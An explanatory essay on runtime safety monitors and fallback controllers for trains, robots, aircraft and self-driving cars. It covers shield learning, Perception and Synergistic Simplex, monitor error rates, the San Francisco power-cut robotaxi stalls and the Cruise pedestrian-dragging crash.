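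Suppose the designers know only that the train's brakes achieve at least 1 metre per second squared. In fact they achieve 2, and the train can measure this with a random error whose standard deviation is 0.2. If the average of n independent readings is m, the monitor can count on braking of at least

m − 4.75 × 0.2/√n

with a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong. If the readings average exactly 2, the required distance shrinks like this:

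| Readings averaged | Braking the monitor can count on | Distance needed to allow acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 m/s² | 241 m |
| 1 | 1.05 m/s² | 231 m |
| 25 | 1.81 m/s² | 142 m |
| 100 | 1.90 m/s² | 136 m |

A perfectly informed monitor would require 130.75 metres, so 25 readings remove about nine-tenths of the unnecessary distance.

Each calculation of this kind has a small chance of producing a false bound. Feng and colleagues therefore give the machine a safety budget, the total probability of failure that its designers will accept, and every calculation uses up part of it. When the budget runs out, the monitor keeps its existing bounds and stops calculating new ones. This guarantees that the machine stays safe with a probability of at least 1 minus the budget, which is slightly weaker than an absolute proof.

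The machine could bias the result by taking many readings and using only the most favourable ones. To prevent this, the part that decides which readings to combine receives the time and place of each reading, but not its value. It also cannot reuse a reading in a later control cycle, because earlier readings may have influenced where the train went next.

Some quantities change from place to place, such as the slope's effect on the train in the version with an unknown slope. This effect changes by at most k per metre, so a reading taken 50 metres away adds 50k of uncertainty. Using only nearby readings keeps this uncertainty small, but averaging many readings reduces the random error more. Feng and colleagues let a learning algorithm choose how many readings to combine. It learned to use small batches on irregular tracks with accurate sensors and larger batches on smoother tracks with noisy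 sensors. A bad choice wastes some of the budget but cannot raise the probability that the train is unsafe above the agreed limit.

They tested the method in four simulated case studies:

- A train carries goods up and down the same hill.
- A train has to adapt to a variety of unfamiliar tracks.
- A robot with a lamp has to find a bridge over a river at night.
- An aircraft meets another aircraft that may or may not be following the rules for avoiding collisions.

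In each case they trained a controller with no shield, one with a fixed shield and one with an adaptive shield. The scores below measure how well the trained controllers did their tasks, and the last column gives the average number of crashes per training run without a shield.

| Case study | Score, no shield | Score, fixed shield | Score, adaptive shield | Crashes, no shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
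| Train on one hill | 8.3 | 5.5 | 7.0 | 111 |
| Train, irregular tracks | 10.0 | 5.8 | 9.1 | 103 |
| Train, smoother tracks | 9.5 | 5.8 | 9.1 | 94 |
| Robot at the river | 3.9 | −5.0 | 4.2 | 326 |
| Aircraft | 6.7 | 4.5 | 6.6 | 987 |

Neither kind of shield allowed a crash during training or testing. The fixed shield reduced performance, and the adaptive one recovered about half of that loss on the hill and nearly all of it for the aircraft. The fixed shield's drawback was clearest with the robot, which could never cross the river because the shield never learned where the bridge was. With the adaptive shield, the robot learned to approach the river, switch on its lamp and walk along the bank until it saw the bridge.

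In the aircraft study, the shield at first treats the other aircraft as hostile instead of assuming it is reasonable. It allows a gentler manoeuvre only after observations show that the other aircraft is following the rules. Gathering enough observations takes time, which a car may not have when an unfamiliar vehicle pulls out in front of it.

The method needs an expert to write the model and choose a suitable invariant. Feng and colleagues' case studies required 32 proofs. Of these, 27 were automatic or nearly so, and an experienced user could do each of the other five in under an hour. The shields added at most 15 per cent to the training time. All the tests ran in simulators that matched the models, so they show how much performance a monitor can recover by learning, but not how well the models describe real trains or aircraft.

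### Several fallback controllers

The recoverable region depends on what the fallback controller can do. If there are several fallbacks, the monitor can allow a command as long as at least one could still recover the system. Hobbs and colleagues report that Auto GCAS has one recovery manoeuvre, while a related system for avoiding other aircraft has nine. A system with several manoeuvres can wait until only one still works, and then use it.

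Jäger and colleagues applied this idea to a wheeled delivery robot that has to stay within a metre of its planned path. They used two versions of a simple steering rule as fallbacks. Both aim at a point further along the path, but one drives at 1 metre per second and the other at 1.5. The slower version can recover from more positions, while the faster one usually returns to the path sooner.

They calculated each fallback's recoverable region in advance. First they proved that the robot settles back onto the path from any state in a small oval around it. Then they divided the remaining states into cells and calculated every route the robot could take from each cell. They kept a cell if all those routes stayed within the metre and led into the oval. This took about 100 minutes per fallback on a laptop.

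They also made separate calculations for different amounts of bend in the path, so on a gentle bend the monitor can ignore states that are dangerous only on a sharp one. At run time the monitor only looks up the answer, which took 0.028 milliseconds on average and at most 4.13 milliseconds, within a 50-millisecond control cycle.

In 1,000 simulated runs for each set-up, the researchers reversed the main controller's steering for three seconds. With only the faster fallback, the monitor intervened when the robot was 39 centimetres from the path on average. With both fallbacks, it could wait until 44 centimetres, about 12 per cent farther. Recovery then took slightly longer, 2.46 seconds instead of 2.34. The robot always stayed within the one-metre limit.

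The real robot needed a stricter monitor than the simulated one. In simulation, which used the same equations as the safety calculation, looking ahead one control cycle was enough. With the same one-cycle prediction, the real robot strayed by up to 11 metres. With a prediction of ten cycles, or half a second, the robot stayed within the limit with either fallback alone, but exceeded it in 3 of 43 interventions with both. Jäger and colleagues traced these failures to the monitor switching directly to the faster fallback. Only a prediction of 15 cycles prevented violations in every set-up.

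With that setting, the robot with both fallbacks never strayed more than 58 centimetres, leaving more than 40 centimetres of its allowance unused. By comparison, the second fallback had gained about 5 centimetres in simulation. The researchers also chose the longer prediction by experiment, so the advance calculation alone no longer guarantees safety. They propose including effects such as wheel slip, which would make the calculation harder but might justify a less cautious setting.

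A strict monitor interferes little if the main controller drives well. In a more ordinary test, a neural network that had learned from a human driver steered the robot around an urban track, with a prediction horizon of 12 cycles. The monitor intervened once per run on average, for about a second at most, not counting interventions at the start and end of the track.

### False alarms

A monitor also intervenes unnecessarily when it misjudges the situation. Making it more sensitive reduces the number of dangers it misses but increases the number of false alarms. Hobbs and colleagues point out that the right balance depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. An elevator door that reopens for no reason is a small nuisance, so designers can make it very sensitive to people in the way. Auto GCAS must raise very few false alarms, because pilots might otherwise switch it off.

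Even a very low error rate can be too high for a machine that checks its commands many times a second. If a monitor checks 20 commands a second and wrongly rejects one in a million, it will raise a false alarm about every 14 hours of operation. A car driven for an hour a day would then brake for no reason about once every two weeks, possibly with another car close behind.

Jäger and colleagues faced this trade-off in estimating how sharply their robot's path was bending. An estimate from a few nearby points on the path followed sharp turns well, but noise made the monitor intervene needlessly. An estimate from many points suppressed the noise but could miss a sudden bend, which is the more dangerous mistake. They used few points in the idealised simulation and many on the real robot. Even so, the real robot once handed over control for a single cycle because its navigation software had redrawn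 the path.

### When the two controllers work against each other

A monitor can be right every time and still prevent a machine from completing its task. For example, a self-driving car may need to change lanes to reach its exit on a road where every driver travels at 20 metres per second and stays 40 metres behind the next car. If the car's monitor requires 50.6 metres to the car in front, it will reject every gap the planner proposes, and the car will stay safe but miss its exit.

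After building a verified fallback controller for collision avoidance, Kouskoulas, Genin and colleagues at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory warned in *Verification of Safety in Artificial Intelligence and Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2021) that the main and fallback controllers may interfere with each other "so that progress toward the goal is impeded". They give no figures for how often this happens, but it follows easily from the layered design, because the main controller need not take the monitor's limits into account and the monitor enforces them regardless of the goal.

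One remedy is to train the main controller with the monitor in place. Feng and colleagues did this and also gave their controllers the current bounds and the remaining safety budget. A controller can then learn which proposals the monitor will reject and find another way to its goal, as the robot did at the river. But a controller trained around one monitor may do worse with another, so engineers are less free to change one without the other.

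Kouskoulas and colleagues responded by trying to verify the neural network itself, so that it would need no fallback. They demonstrated this on a network that steers an aircraft away from collisions, after narrowing down the inputs they had to check. Like other neural network verification, this approach works only for small networks.

A third option is to build the safety limits into the planner. *Perspectives on the System-level Design of a Safe Autonomous Driving Stack* (Hawasly, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2022) describes how the British company Five did this. Its planner requires every path to avoid collisions and stay on the road, and searches the paths that qualify for one that makes good progress and gives a smooth ride. Because it handles safety and progress together, it does not plan manoeuvres that a separate monitor would reject.

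The search can be slow, so Five trained a neural network to suggest a path and used a quicker search to correct it. If that search does not finish in time, the path may still break some of the conditions. A car that relies on this planner therefore needs either a separate check or a safe path in reserve.

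## What the monitor can perceive

The braking train's monitor needs only the train's position, its speed and the limit set by the scheduler. A car has to find its own limit, which is the nearest thing it might hit. *Runtime Monitoring for Markov Decision Processes* (2021) points out that a monitor has only sensor output, so it must infer the true state of the world. A proof that the monitor calculates correctly does not protect against a wrong inference.

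Self-driving cars usually rely on neural networks to find and identify the objects around them. A monitor that uses the networks' list of objects therefore depends on the kind of unverified software it is supposed to guard against.

### How one missed object defeats both layers

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second towards a truck that has stopped across the road. The car can brake at 4 metres per second squared, so it needs 50 metres to stop. The perception network misses the truck and leaves it off the list of objects, so the planner proposes to keep going. The monitor checks the next 50 metres, finds no listed object there and approves. It repeats this correct calculation in every cycle until the car hits the truck. The fallback controller could have stopped the car, but the monitor never activated it.

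Such failures occurred in four fatal crashes of cars under automated control that Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022) examined in *Perception Simplex*. In three of them, the system did not detect a large object in the car's path: a truck, a white semi-trailer and a crash attenuator (a cushion in front of a roadside barrier). In the fourth, the system changed its classification of a pedestrian and ended up ignoring her. Bansal and colleagues caution that the missed detections did not necessarily cause the crashes. Four crashes are also too few to show how common the problem is, and the paper leaves out more than a dozen other fatal crashes because no public report was available.

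The monitor needs a way of finding obstacles that fails in different circumstances from the perception network, preferably one whose failures engineers can predict. A second copy of the network would not help, because it would miss the same truck as the first.

### Perception Simplex

Perception Simplex, which Sha helped to develop, applies his layered design to perception. The usual self-driving software runs the car, while a separate safety layer looks for obstacles with a much simpler method. The safety layer compares the obstacles it finds with those the driving software detected, and brakes to a full stop if the software has missed something dangerous.

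The safety layer can be simple because it does not classify objects. To avoid every obstacle, a car only has to stay out of the total area that obstacles cover, so the monitor needs to detect where that area is but not what is in it. This also means that it cannot lose track of a pedestrian by reclassifying her.

Bansal and colleagues drop other information for similar reasons. An object's height matters only if the car could pass under it. The monitor can ignore anything completely hidden behind a wall, since a car that avoids the wall also avoids what is behind it. Underestimating a distance makes the car brake early, but overestimating it can cause a crash, so the designers need a firm limit only on overestimates. These simplifications reduce each obstacle to a line on the road that the car must not cross.

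The safety layer finds obstacles with an existing method called Depth Clustering. A lidar on the roof sends out laser beams at different downward angles and measures how far each one travels. The method treats the point hit by the lowest beam as road and, starting there, calculates the slope between each point and the next. It marks an obstacle where the slope changes by more than 10 degrees.

Suppose one beam hits the road 29 metres away and the next hits the front of a box 30 metres away, 9 centimetres above the ground. The line between these points rises at only 5 degrees, so the method counts both as road. If a third beam hits the box at 26 centimetres, the line from the second point to the third is vertical, so the method detects the box. At 30 metres, this lidar is therefore certain to detect a box 26 centimetres tall but may miss one of 15 centimetres.

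The beams spread out with distance, so an object has to be taller to be detected further away. Bansal and colleagues proved exactly when the method detects an object, including objects on slopes and objects whose lower edge is off the ground. As a simplified version of the result, they give the rule

y ≥ ax + b,

where y is the object's height, x is its distance, and a and b depend on the sensor. Nobody can write down a comparable rule for a large neural network.

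The rule also gives the car a speed limit. Suppose the car has to stop for anything at least 26 centimetres tall, which it is certain to detect at 30 metres. If the lidar scans twice a second and the car brakes at 4 metres per second squared, its speed v must satisfy

v/2 + v²/8 ≤ 30.

The first term is the distance the car may cover before the next scan, and the second is its braking distance. The highest speed that satisfies the condition is 13.6 metres per second, or 49 km/h. The car can drive faster only if it has a better sensor or stronger brakes, or if its designers accept that it may hit low objects.

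The proof holds only under certain conditions:

- The beams must come back. Smoke, fog, glass and very reflective or very dark surfaces can prevent this. By Bansal and colleagues' rule of thumb, haze cuts the lidar's range to a tenth and dense fog to a hundredth. A range of 75 metres would shrink to 75 centimetres, which is too short for a beam from the roof even to reach the road.
- The object must be wide enough. At 75 metres, the lidar they used as an example can miss anything narrower than about 17 centimetres, and it can never detect a thin sheet that is edge-on to the beam.
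- The object must be steep enough. A surface that rises at less than 10 degrees counts as road.
- The object must be standing still or moving away from the car.

The last condition excludes many dangers on a city street. The proof would not strictly have covered the pedestrian whom the automated system ignored, because she was crossing the road, although the detector would probably have found her. Still, engineers can state these conditions before the car is on the road and restrict its use accordingly, for example by slowing it down in haze. They have no such list of the circumstances in which a network will overlook a truck.

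### What passes between the layers in Synergistic Simplex

A safety layer without lane information may stop the vehicle for a car parked safely beside the road. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026), a later design from largely the same group, is meant to prevent this by letting the two layers pass information in both directions.

In the earlier design, the car brakes when the safety layer detects an obstacle that the planner has missed. In the new one, the safety layer sends the planner the obstacle's location and requests another plan. It checks the new plan in the same way as the first and brakes if that plan is also unsafe. The car therefore carries out either a plan that has passed the check or the braking fallback, so the original Simplex proof still works, provided the planner returns its new plan in time.

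In turn, the neural network sends lane positions to the safety layer. The safety layer still brakes for an obstacle in the car's own lane, but it only releases the throttle for one in the next lane and ignores anything further away.

This second link is more controversial, because a verified component now relies on an unverified one. Perception Simplex guarantees that the car will not crash if obstacle detection is the only thing that fails. Bansal and colleagues prove that the new design keeps this guarantee, provided that obstacle detection and the function that supplies the borrowed lane information do not use each other's output. Then, if only obstacle detection has failed, the lane information is still correct and the safety layer brakes when it should.

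The safety layer is not allowed to use anything that feeds data to the obstacle detector. Suppose a program cleans up the lidar data before the detector receives it, and deletes the points that belong to a truck. If the safety layer used the cleaned data too, both would miss the truck.

### How much braking the exchange prevents

Bansal and colleagues tested the lane link in the driving simulator CARLA, using the end-to-end network TransFuser++ as the complex controller. To imitate a missed obstacle, they recorded the network's commands on an empty road and replayed them with a stationary obstacle in place. They ran each design ten times with the obstacle in the car's lane and ten times with it in a neighbouring lane, close to the car's own.

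| Design | Runs with a collision, obstacle in lane | Routes completed, obstacle in next lane | Average time for completed routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10.5 s |
| Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 15.3 s |
| Synergistic Simplex | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 15.1 s |

Both layered designs prevented every collision, and the lane information removed most unnecessary stops. Neither design completed a route when the obstacle was in the car's lane, because a run ended as soon as the car stopped.

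TransFuser++ cannot accept instructions to plan around an obstacle, so the researchers tested the other link separately, with a different planner in nuPlan. In 29 of 39 runs, the planner changed lanes early enough to complete the route. In CARLA, every run with a safety layer and an obstacle in the lane ended in an emergency stop. Because the simulators and planners differed, the comparison shows only that the link can help if the planner reacts quickly. Nobody has yet tested the two links together.

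The CARLA roads had clear weather and no traffic. More importantly, the researchers assumed that the network would identify the lanes correctly. Their experiments therefore show how much the car gains from good lane information but not what happens when that information is wrong.

### Should the monitor borrow at all?

According to Bansal and colleagues, safety certification standards forbid a safety layer from using unverified machine learning output. They argue that the ban is stricter than necessary, because a car with faulty lane detection might drift into oncoming traffic even if the safety layer never used the lane data. They compare lane detection to the brakes, which every Simplex design for a car assumes will work.

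The comparison has a weakness. If lane detection and obstacle detection fail together, Perception Simplex can still stop for a truck in the car's lane, while Synergistic Simplex may place the truck in the next lane and only release the throttle. The paper's own formulas show the difference. Let p be the chance that wrong lane information makes the car crash by itself, q the chance that an undetected obstacle does so when there is no safety layer, and r the chance that the wrong lanes mislead the safety layer. When both detectors have failed, the chances of a crash are:

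- p for Perception Simplex
- p + qr − pqr for Synergistic Simplex
- p + q − pq for the network alone

If p is 10 per cent, q is 80 per cent and r is 50 per cent, these come to 10, 46 and 82 per cent. Bansal and colleagues call the additional risk marginal, but that is true only if such double failures are rare or seldom mislead the safety layer.

Double failures may not be rare. In the CARLA tests, a single network produced both the lanes and the obstacles from the same camera and lidar data. Bansal and colleagues count the two outputs as independent because neither is calculated from the other, but a network of this kind does much of its processing in layers that serve both tasks. A fault in those layers could corrupt both outputs and reach the safety layer through the lanes. The ban on borrowing from anything that feeds the obstacle detector was meant to prevent this.

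A fully independent monitor also has drawbacks. If it lets a machine complete only a tenth of its journeys past harmless obstacles, the machine is of little use, and its owners would be tempted to switch the monitor off. Other ways to deal with incomplete information don't involve borrowing information, but they also tend to make the machine more cautious. Phan, Grosu and colleagues designed a Simplex system for mobile robots with blind spots, which assumes that nearby obstacles may cover more space than the robot has detected. *Safety Assurance for Autonomous Systems with Multiple Sensor Modalities* proposes checking whether different sensors agree. If they don't, the system widens the last estimate on which they agreed to cover what may have happened since.

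*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a middle position in which learned perception supplies facts to the rest of the system, but only through an explicit interface that states how certain each fact is and under what conditions it holds. When those conditions fail, the component should report "unknown". A safety layer that received "unknown" instead of a lane could fall back to braking for everything nearby, as Perception Simplex does. This works only if the network detects its own uncertainty, and a network can give a wrong answer with high confidence.

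If the monitor uses a network's output only to add obstacles to its own list, a mistake by the network can cause an unnecessary stop but cannot hide a truck that the lidar has found. Synergistic Simplex uses the network's lane detections to disregard obstacles, so a mistake in them can make the monitor ignore a real hazard. Designers could keep the stronger guarantee by letting the network add obstacles but requiring separate evidence, such as a surveyed map, before the monitor disregards one.

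### The monitor as an imperfect sensor

The proofs for both designs treat the simple detector as perfect within its limits. Engineers can instead accept that the monitor will sometimes be wrong and measure how often. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, 2026) explains that the computer scientist Sylvester Kaczmarek treats the monitor as a sensor with random errors, described by its rate of missed dangers, its rate of false alarms and the distribution of its delays. Kaczmarek uses these properties to derive an upper limit on the risk of failure over a given period.

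A simplified calculation shows why all three matter. Suppose a monitor misses 1 per cent of dangers, and 2 per cent of its correct alarms come too late for the car to stop. The chance that a danger gets past it is then

0.01 + 0.99 × 0.02 = 0.0298,

or about 3 per cent. If the complex controller creates ten separate dangers in a year, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.9702¹⁰, or 26 per cent. Eliminating every miss would reduce this only to 18 per cent, because most of the risk comes from late alarms. If the monitor also raises one false alarm per 100 hours and the car drives 1,000 hours a year, passengers will experience about ten unnecessary stops, as many as there are real dangers.

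Engineers have to measure the whole delay, starting when the danger appears. In Kaczmarek's *Verifiable Control and Calibrated Trust in Embodied Neuromorphic Agents for Safety-Critical Applications*, a rule-based monitor for a lunar rover takes a median of 0.35 milliseconds to complete its check, and 0.48 milliseconds or less 99 per cent of the time. These figures cover only the checking and the choice of a safe action. A lidar that scans twice a second can delay the start of the check by up to 500 milliseconds, during which a car moving at 20 metres per second travels 10 metres. *Efficient Runtime Verification of Real-Time Systems under Parametric Communication Delays* (2024) notes that theories of monitoring tend to assume that the monitor observes events immediately.

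The calculation also treats errors as independent, but perception errors often persist from one scan to the next. Suppose a detector has a 10 per cent chance of missing a truck in each scan and gets ten scans as the car approaches. If the misses are independent, the chance of missing the truck every time is one in ten billion. But if the detector misses the truck because it is white against a bright sky, all ten scans may fail for the same reason, and the chance could be close to 10 per cent. Engineers therefore need to measure misses per encounter with a danger, not per scan.

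A monitor's measured error rates also change when conditions change. *RESCUE* (2026) tested monitors for robots controlled by networks that turn images and written instructions into movements. One monitor, tuned to a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, reached 26.5 per cent in the test. Timing was also a problem. With one of the robot controllers, alarms raised at random moments would have come too late in about 73 per cent of the failures that were at first recoverable, because the chance to recover often ended early. On one set of tasks, the monitor's timing was no better than random.

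*Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) gives a formula for how far a miss rate can drift. The chance of a miss is at most

δ + 1/(n + 1) + D,

where δ is the miss rate the designers aimed for, n is the number of examples they used to set the alarm, and D measures how much operation differs from those examples, from 0 for no difference to 1. With a target of 5 per cent and 99 examples, the limit is 6 per cent if nothing has changed. If D is 0.2, it rises to 26 per cent. More examples shrink only the middle term, and engineers cannot measure D in advance for situations they have not thought of.

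Tuning a monitor cannot recover information that its sensors do not provide. *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (2026) defines an ideal monitor as one that estimates risk as accurately as the available observations allow, and a cautious monitor as one whose estimate is never lower than the ideal monitor's. Even the ideal monitor can be wrong when two different situations produce the same observations, and so can a cautious one.

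### What geometry cannot reveal

Many different situations look the same to a lidar detector like the one in Perception Simplex. For example, a gap between two cones has the same shape whether the lane behind it is open or closed.

| Situation | What the detector finds | What it cannot tell |
|---|---|---|
| Cones across a closed lane | Narrow objects with gaps between them | Cars must not drive through the gaps |
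| A police officer directing traffic | An object the size of a person | The officer's hand signal means stop |
| A school bus with flashing lights | A large object | Children may be about to cross |
| A red traffic light | An object above the road | The car must wait |
| A flooded lane | A flat surface, or no reflection | The water is too deep |

All of these situations except the flood are dangerous because of what something means. The safety layer does not process meaning, which keeps it simple enough to analyse. It would therefore let a car into a closed lane, and its proof would not cover the workers there, because they move.

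A designer could add a network that recognises closures, signals and flashing lights, and allow it only to add restrictions on the car. The lidar guarantee would still hold, because the network could not cancel a stop. But if the planner uses the same network, the monitor will also miss any closure that the planner misses. A separately trained network would help only with closures that it recognises and the planner's network does not. Engineers would have to test both networks on the same closures to find out how many such closures there are.

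## What the system does after the monitor intervenes

A monitor that detects a danger in time can prevent harm only if the machine has something safe to do instead. The Simplex proof assumes that such an action exists. For a train, the obvious fallback is to brake, but many machines have no single action that is safe everywhere.

### Where stopping is safe

| Machine | Usual fallback | When the fallback can cause harm |
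|---|---|---|
| Train | Brake to a stop | The train is on fire in a tunnel |
| Factory robot arm | Stop moving | The arm is pressing someone against a wall |
| Aeroplane | Fly in a circle | Fuel is running out |
| Car | Pull over and stop | The road has no shoulder, or an ambulance needs to get past |

A stopped train is safe mainly because the signals keep other trains away from it, and a factory can put a fence around a robot arm. Engineers control the surroundings in both cases, so stopping is rarely dangerous and they can plan for the exceptions. An aeroplane cannot stop in the air, and circling only gives people time to find a better solution.

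A car can nearly always stop, but it then depends on other drivers to avoid it. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* describes a Waymo car, not yet qualified for freeways, that a routing error sent onto US 101 near the Golden Gate Bridge. The road had no shoulder, so the car stopped in the right-hand lane, about 30 metres past an entrance ramp. Four vehicles steered around it over the next two minutes and 18 seconds. Then another driver tried to pass it, and the attempt went wrong. A monitor that checks only whether the car will hit something would have classified the stop as a success.

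### The minimal risk condition

In driving standards, a minimal risk condition is the state that a car should reach when it cannot continue its trip. SAE International's *J3016* (2021), which defines the levels of driving automation, describes it as a "stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash. At Levels 4 and 5, where no human has to be ready to take over, the car must be able to reach this condition by itself. It may stop in its lane, leave the road or return to its depot, depending on what has failed and where. According to Connected Automated Driving's *Minimal risk condition*, a car with a minor sensor fault might stop on a highway's hard shoulder, while a slow city shuttle with a damaged lidar might halt at once.

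*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) points out that, despite the name, the definition does not require the risk to be minimal in any objective sense.

Stanford CIS (2022), the university's Center for Internet and Society, published a stronger criticism. If the minimal risk condition is whatever state a given system can reach, then any car that reliably stops somewhere reaches it. A Level 3 car, which needs a human to take over, would then count as Level 4 as long as it could stop in its lane. The proposed remedy separates the condition that a system can *attain* from the condition that people should *expect* of it, given the state of the vehicle and the road. Three examples show the difference:

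- A driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic. Nobody could get the car to the shoulder, so stopping in the lane is both attainable and expected.
- A blizzard blocks a narrow road. Stopping in the lane is again the best that any driver could do.
- A collision with a deer destroys the car's sensors. Stopping in the lane may be the best that the damaged system can manage, but the car could still reach the shoulder, so the system has failed.

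Engineers can use this distinction to evaluate a fallback. It was also relevant when hundreds of undamaged cars stopped in the streets of San Francisco.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars had a simple rule to treat intersections with dark signals as four-way stops, where drivers stop and take turns. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

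But a car would sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it could proceed, and wait for the answer. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when its fleet was smaller. A single request did little harm, because an answer usually came quickly. In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) described what happened as the requests accumulated:

| Time | Event |
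|---|---|
| 12:00 | Cars detect the first dark signals and cross them without notable trouble for several hours |
| 15:00 | Waymo starts calling some cars back because its own facilities have lost power |
| 17:00 | Requests for confirmation begin to far exceed their usual number, and answers slow down |
| 17:55 | Waymo suspends its service and speeds up efforts to park the cars or return them to depots |

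Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. After more than 96 per cent of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. People had to retrieve the car after the rest. Some stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion, but even if all of them had happened at dark signals, the cars would have made more than four crossings for every long stop. The rule for crossing dark signals therefore worked much better than the procedure for confirming it.

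The stopped Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters responding to two fires, including the one at the substation, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. City staff called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one caller spent 53 minutes on hold, The Voice of San Francisco reported. Waymo at first refused to tell regulators how many cars had stalled, citing trade secrets, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). The company released the figures three weeks later.

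Such a queue can grow quickly. Suppose 20 remote workers each answer one request a minute. They can keep up with 18 requests a minute, but if demand rises by about 39 per cent, to 25 a minute, the backlog grows by five a minute. After an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and a car that stops then can block the street for 15 minutes before its request reaches a worker.

In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith noted that some of the waiting robotaxis were also blocking others. If remote workers answer requests in the order they arrive, they may tell a blocked car to go. He suspects that poor methods of sorting and assigning requests can cause longer delays than a shortage of staff alone.

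Cars normally request help at different times and for unrelated reasons, but the power cut led hundreds of them to request it at once for the same reason. Testing a single car would not have revealed the problem, because that car would have received a response and driven on.

Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not appear to have failed and called the event an "operational management failure". That is fair, since Waymo could have suspended its service earlier. But the software also made the cars wait in the road until they got an answer.

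The power cut was foreseeable. Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser at NHTSA, said in Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* that it was "not an edge case", because California often loses power. Waymo had anticipated dark traffic signals and had a good rule for them, but it had not prepared adequately for so many cars sending queries about them at once.

### What Waymo changed

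Waymo made two main changes. A sudden rise in requests about dark signals now triggers an alert, so staff can respond sooner. Staff can also mark a region as blacked out, which tells the cars there that the dark signals are part of a wider outage. Chinmay Jain, a product director at Waymo, told city supervisors in March that cars in such a region no longer need to contact remote assistance about dark signals (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*).

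This should prevent the same queue from forming, but it removes a human check when street conditions are most unusual. During the outage, police officers directed traffic at some intersections. A car that treats such an intersection as a four-way stop has to notice the officer without human help, and Waymo's November 2026 recall over hand signals shows that its cars could get this wrong.

The change also addresses only one reason for many cars to stop together. On 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in traffic after a fireworks display in San Francisco, and some ran out of power and needed towing, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). Campbell's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) reports that Waymo paused service in the city in November after several cars could not get through flooded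 streets and caused traffic jams.

### A pedestrian under the car

Two years before the power cut, a robotaxi owned by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, did harm in the same city because it did not wait. Cruise commissioned the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate, and the investigation included a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Koopman combined the two firms' timelines into one account.

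On the evening of 2 October 2023, the Cruise car and a car with a human driver set off side by side from a traffic light. A pedestrian was crossing ahead of them against the signal. She had crossed the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the other car's lane, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. The human driver hit her at about 35 km/h, and the impact threw her into the Cruise car's path.

| Seconds after the Cruise car hit her | Event |
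|---|---|
| 0 | The car is moving at about 30 km/h, and its software misclassifies the collision as a side impact |
| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | The car stops |
| 1.83 | The car starts to pull over, with the pedestrian underneath |
| Within 5 | Remote staff connect and see that the car is already pulling over |
| 8.8 | The car comes to rest after dragging her about 6 metres |

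She survived with severe injuries. The car might have dragged her up to 30 metres, but her body made a wheel slip, and the software stopped the car because of the slip, still without having recognised that anyone was there.

According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the software responded to a collision by either keeping the car stationary or pulling it over out of traffic, depending on the location of the impact, its apparent severity and who else was involved. Pulling over would have been reasonable after a minor side impact. Carrier Management (2024) reported that Exponent found the software had failed to locate the woman, misjudged which part of the car had hit her and got the car's own position wrong.

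The right fallback was therefore available, but the software picked the other one. Additional fallbacks help only if the system can tell which one fits its situation, which can be especially difficult after a collision. In this case, the car's body hid much of the pedestrian from its lidar. A side camera captured her feet and lower legs throughout, but the software did not identify them as parts of a person.

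Cruise recalled all 950 systems with this software and developed an update that would have kept the car stationary. It estimated that the fault could cause another collision with a risk of serious injury every 10 to 100 million miles. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that the company's fleet drives more than four million miles a week. At that mileage, the same fault would cause such a collision every 2.5 to 25 weeks.

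Koopman recommends that after a collision, a car wait briefly for remote assistance and not move until it has located every vulnerable person nearby, including anyone underneath. He suggests that Cruise's designers may have been reacting to criticism of earlier robotaxis that had stalled and blocked traffic. Waymo's cars later blocked traffic by waiting.

After a collision, moving the car can cause irreversible injury, while blocking a lane for a minute usually does little harm. At a traffic light that is out, proceeding carefully is normal driving, and hundreds of waiting cars can obstruct an ambulance. A rule to always move or always wait will therefore be wrong in one of these situations.

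### Checking each fallback plan while the machine runs

One way to make the fallback less rigid is to let any controller suggest a plan and have the monitor check it. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes a version of Simplex in which neither controller needs a safety proof. The fallback controller can be a neural network, and it can even make mistakes.

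The design relies on plans that are permanently safe. Such a plan is a list of commands that keeps the machine safe at every step, and also afterwards if the machine repeats the last command forever. This must hold under every disturbance that the model allows. The monitor always keeps one such plan in store, and each control cycle has four steps:

1. The complex controller proposes a command.
2. The fallback controller proposes a plan that begins with that command and tries to bring the machine to safety.
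3. The monitor checks whether the plan is permanently safe. If it is, the plan replaces the stored one. If it is not, or if the check takes too long, the stored plan remains.
4. The machine carries out the first command of the stored plan and removes it from the list, unless it is the only command left.

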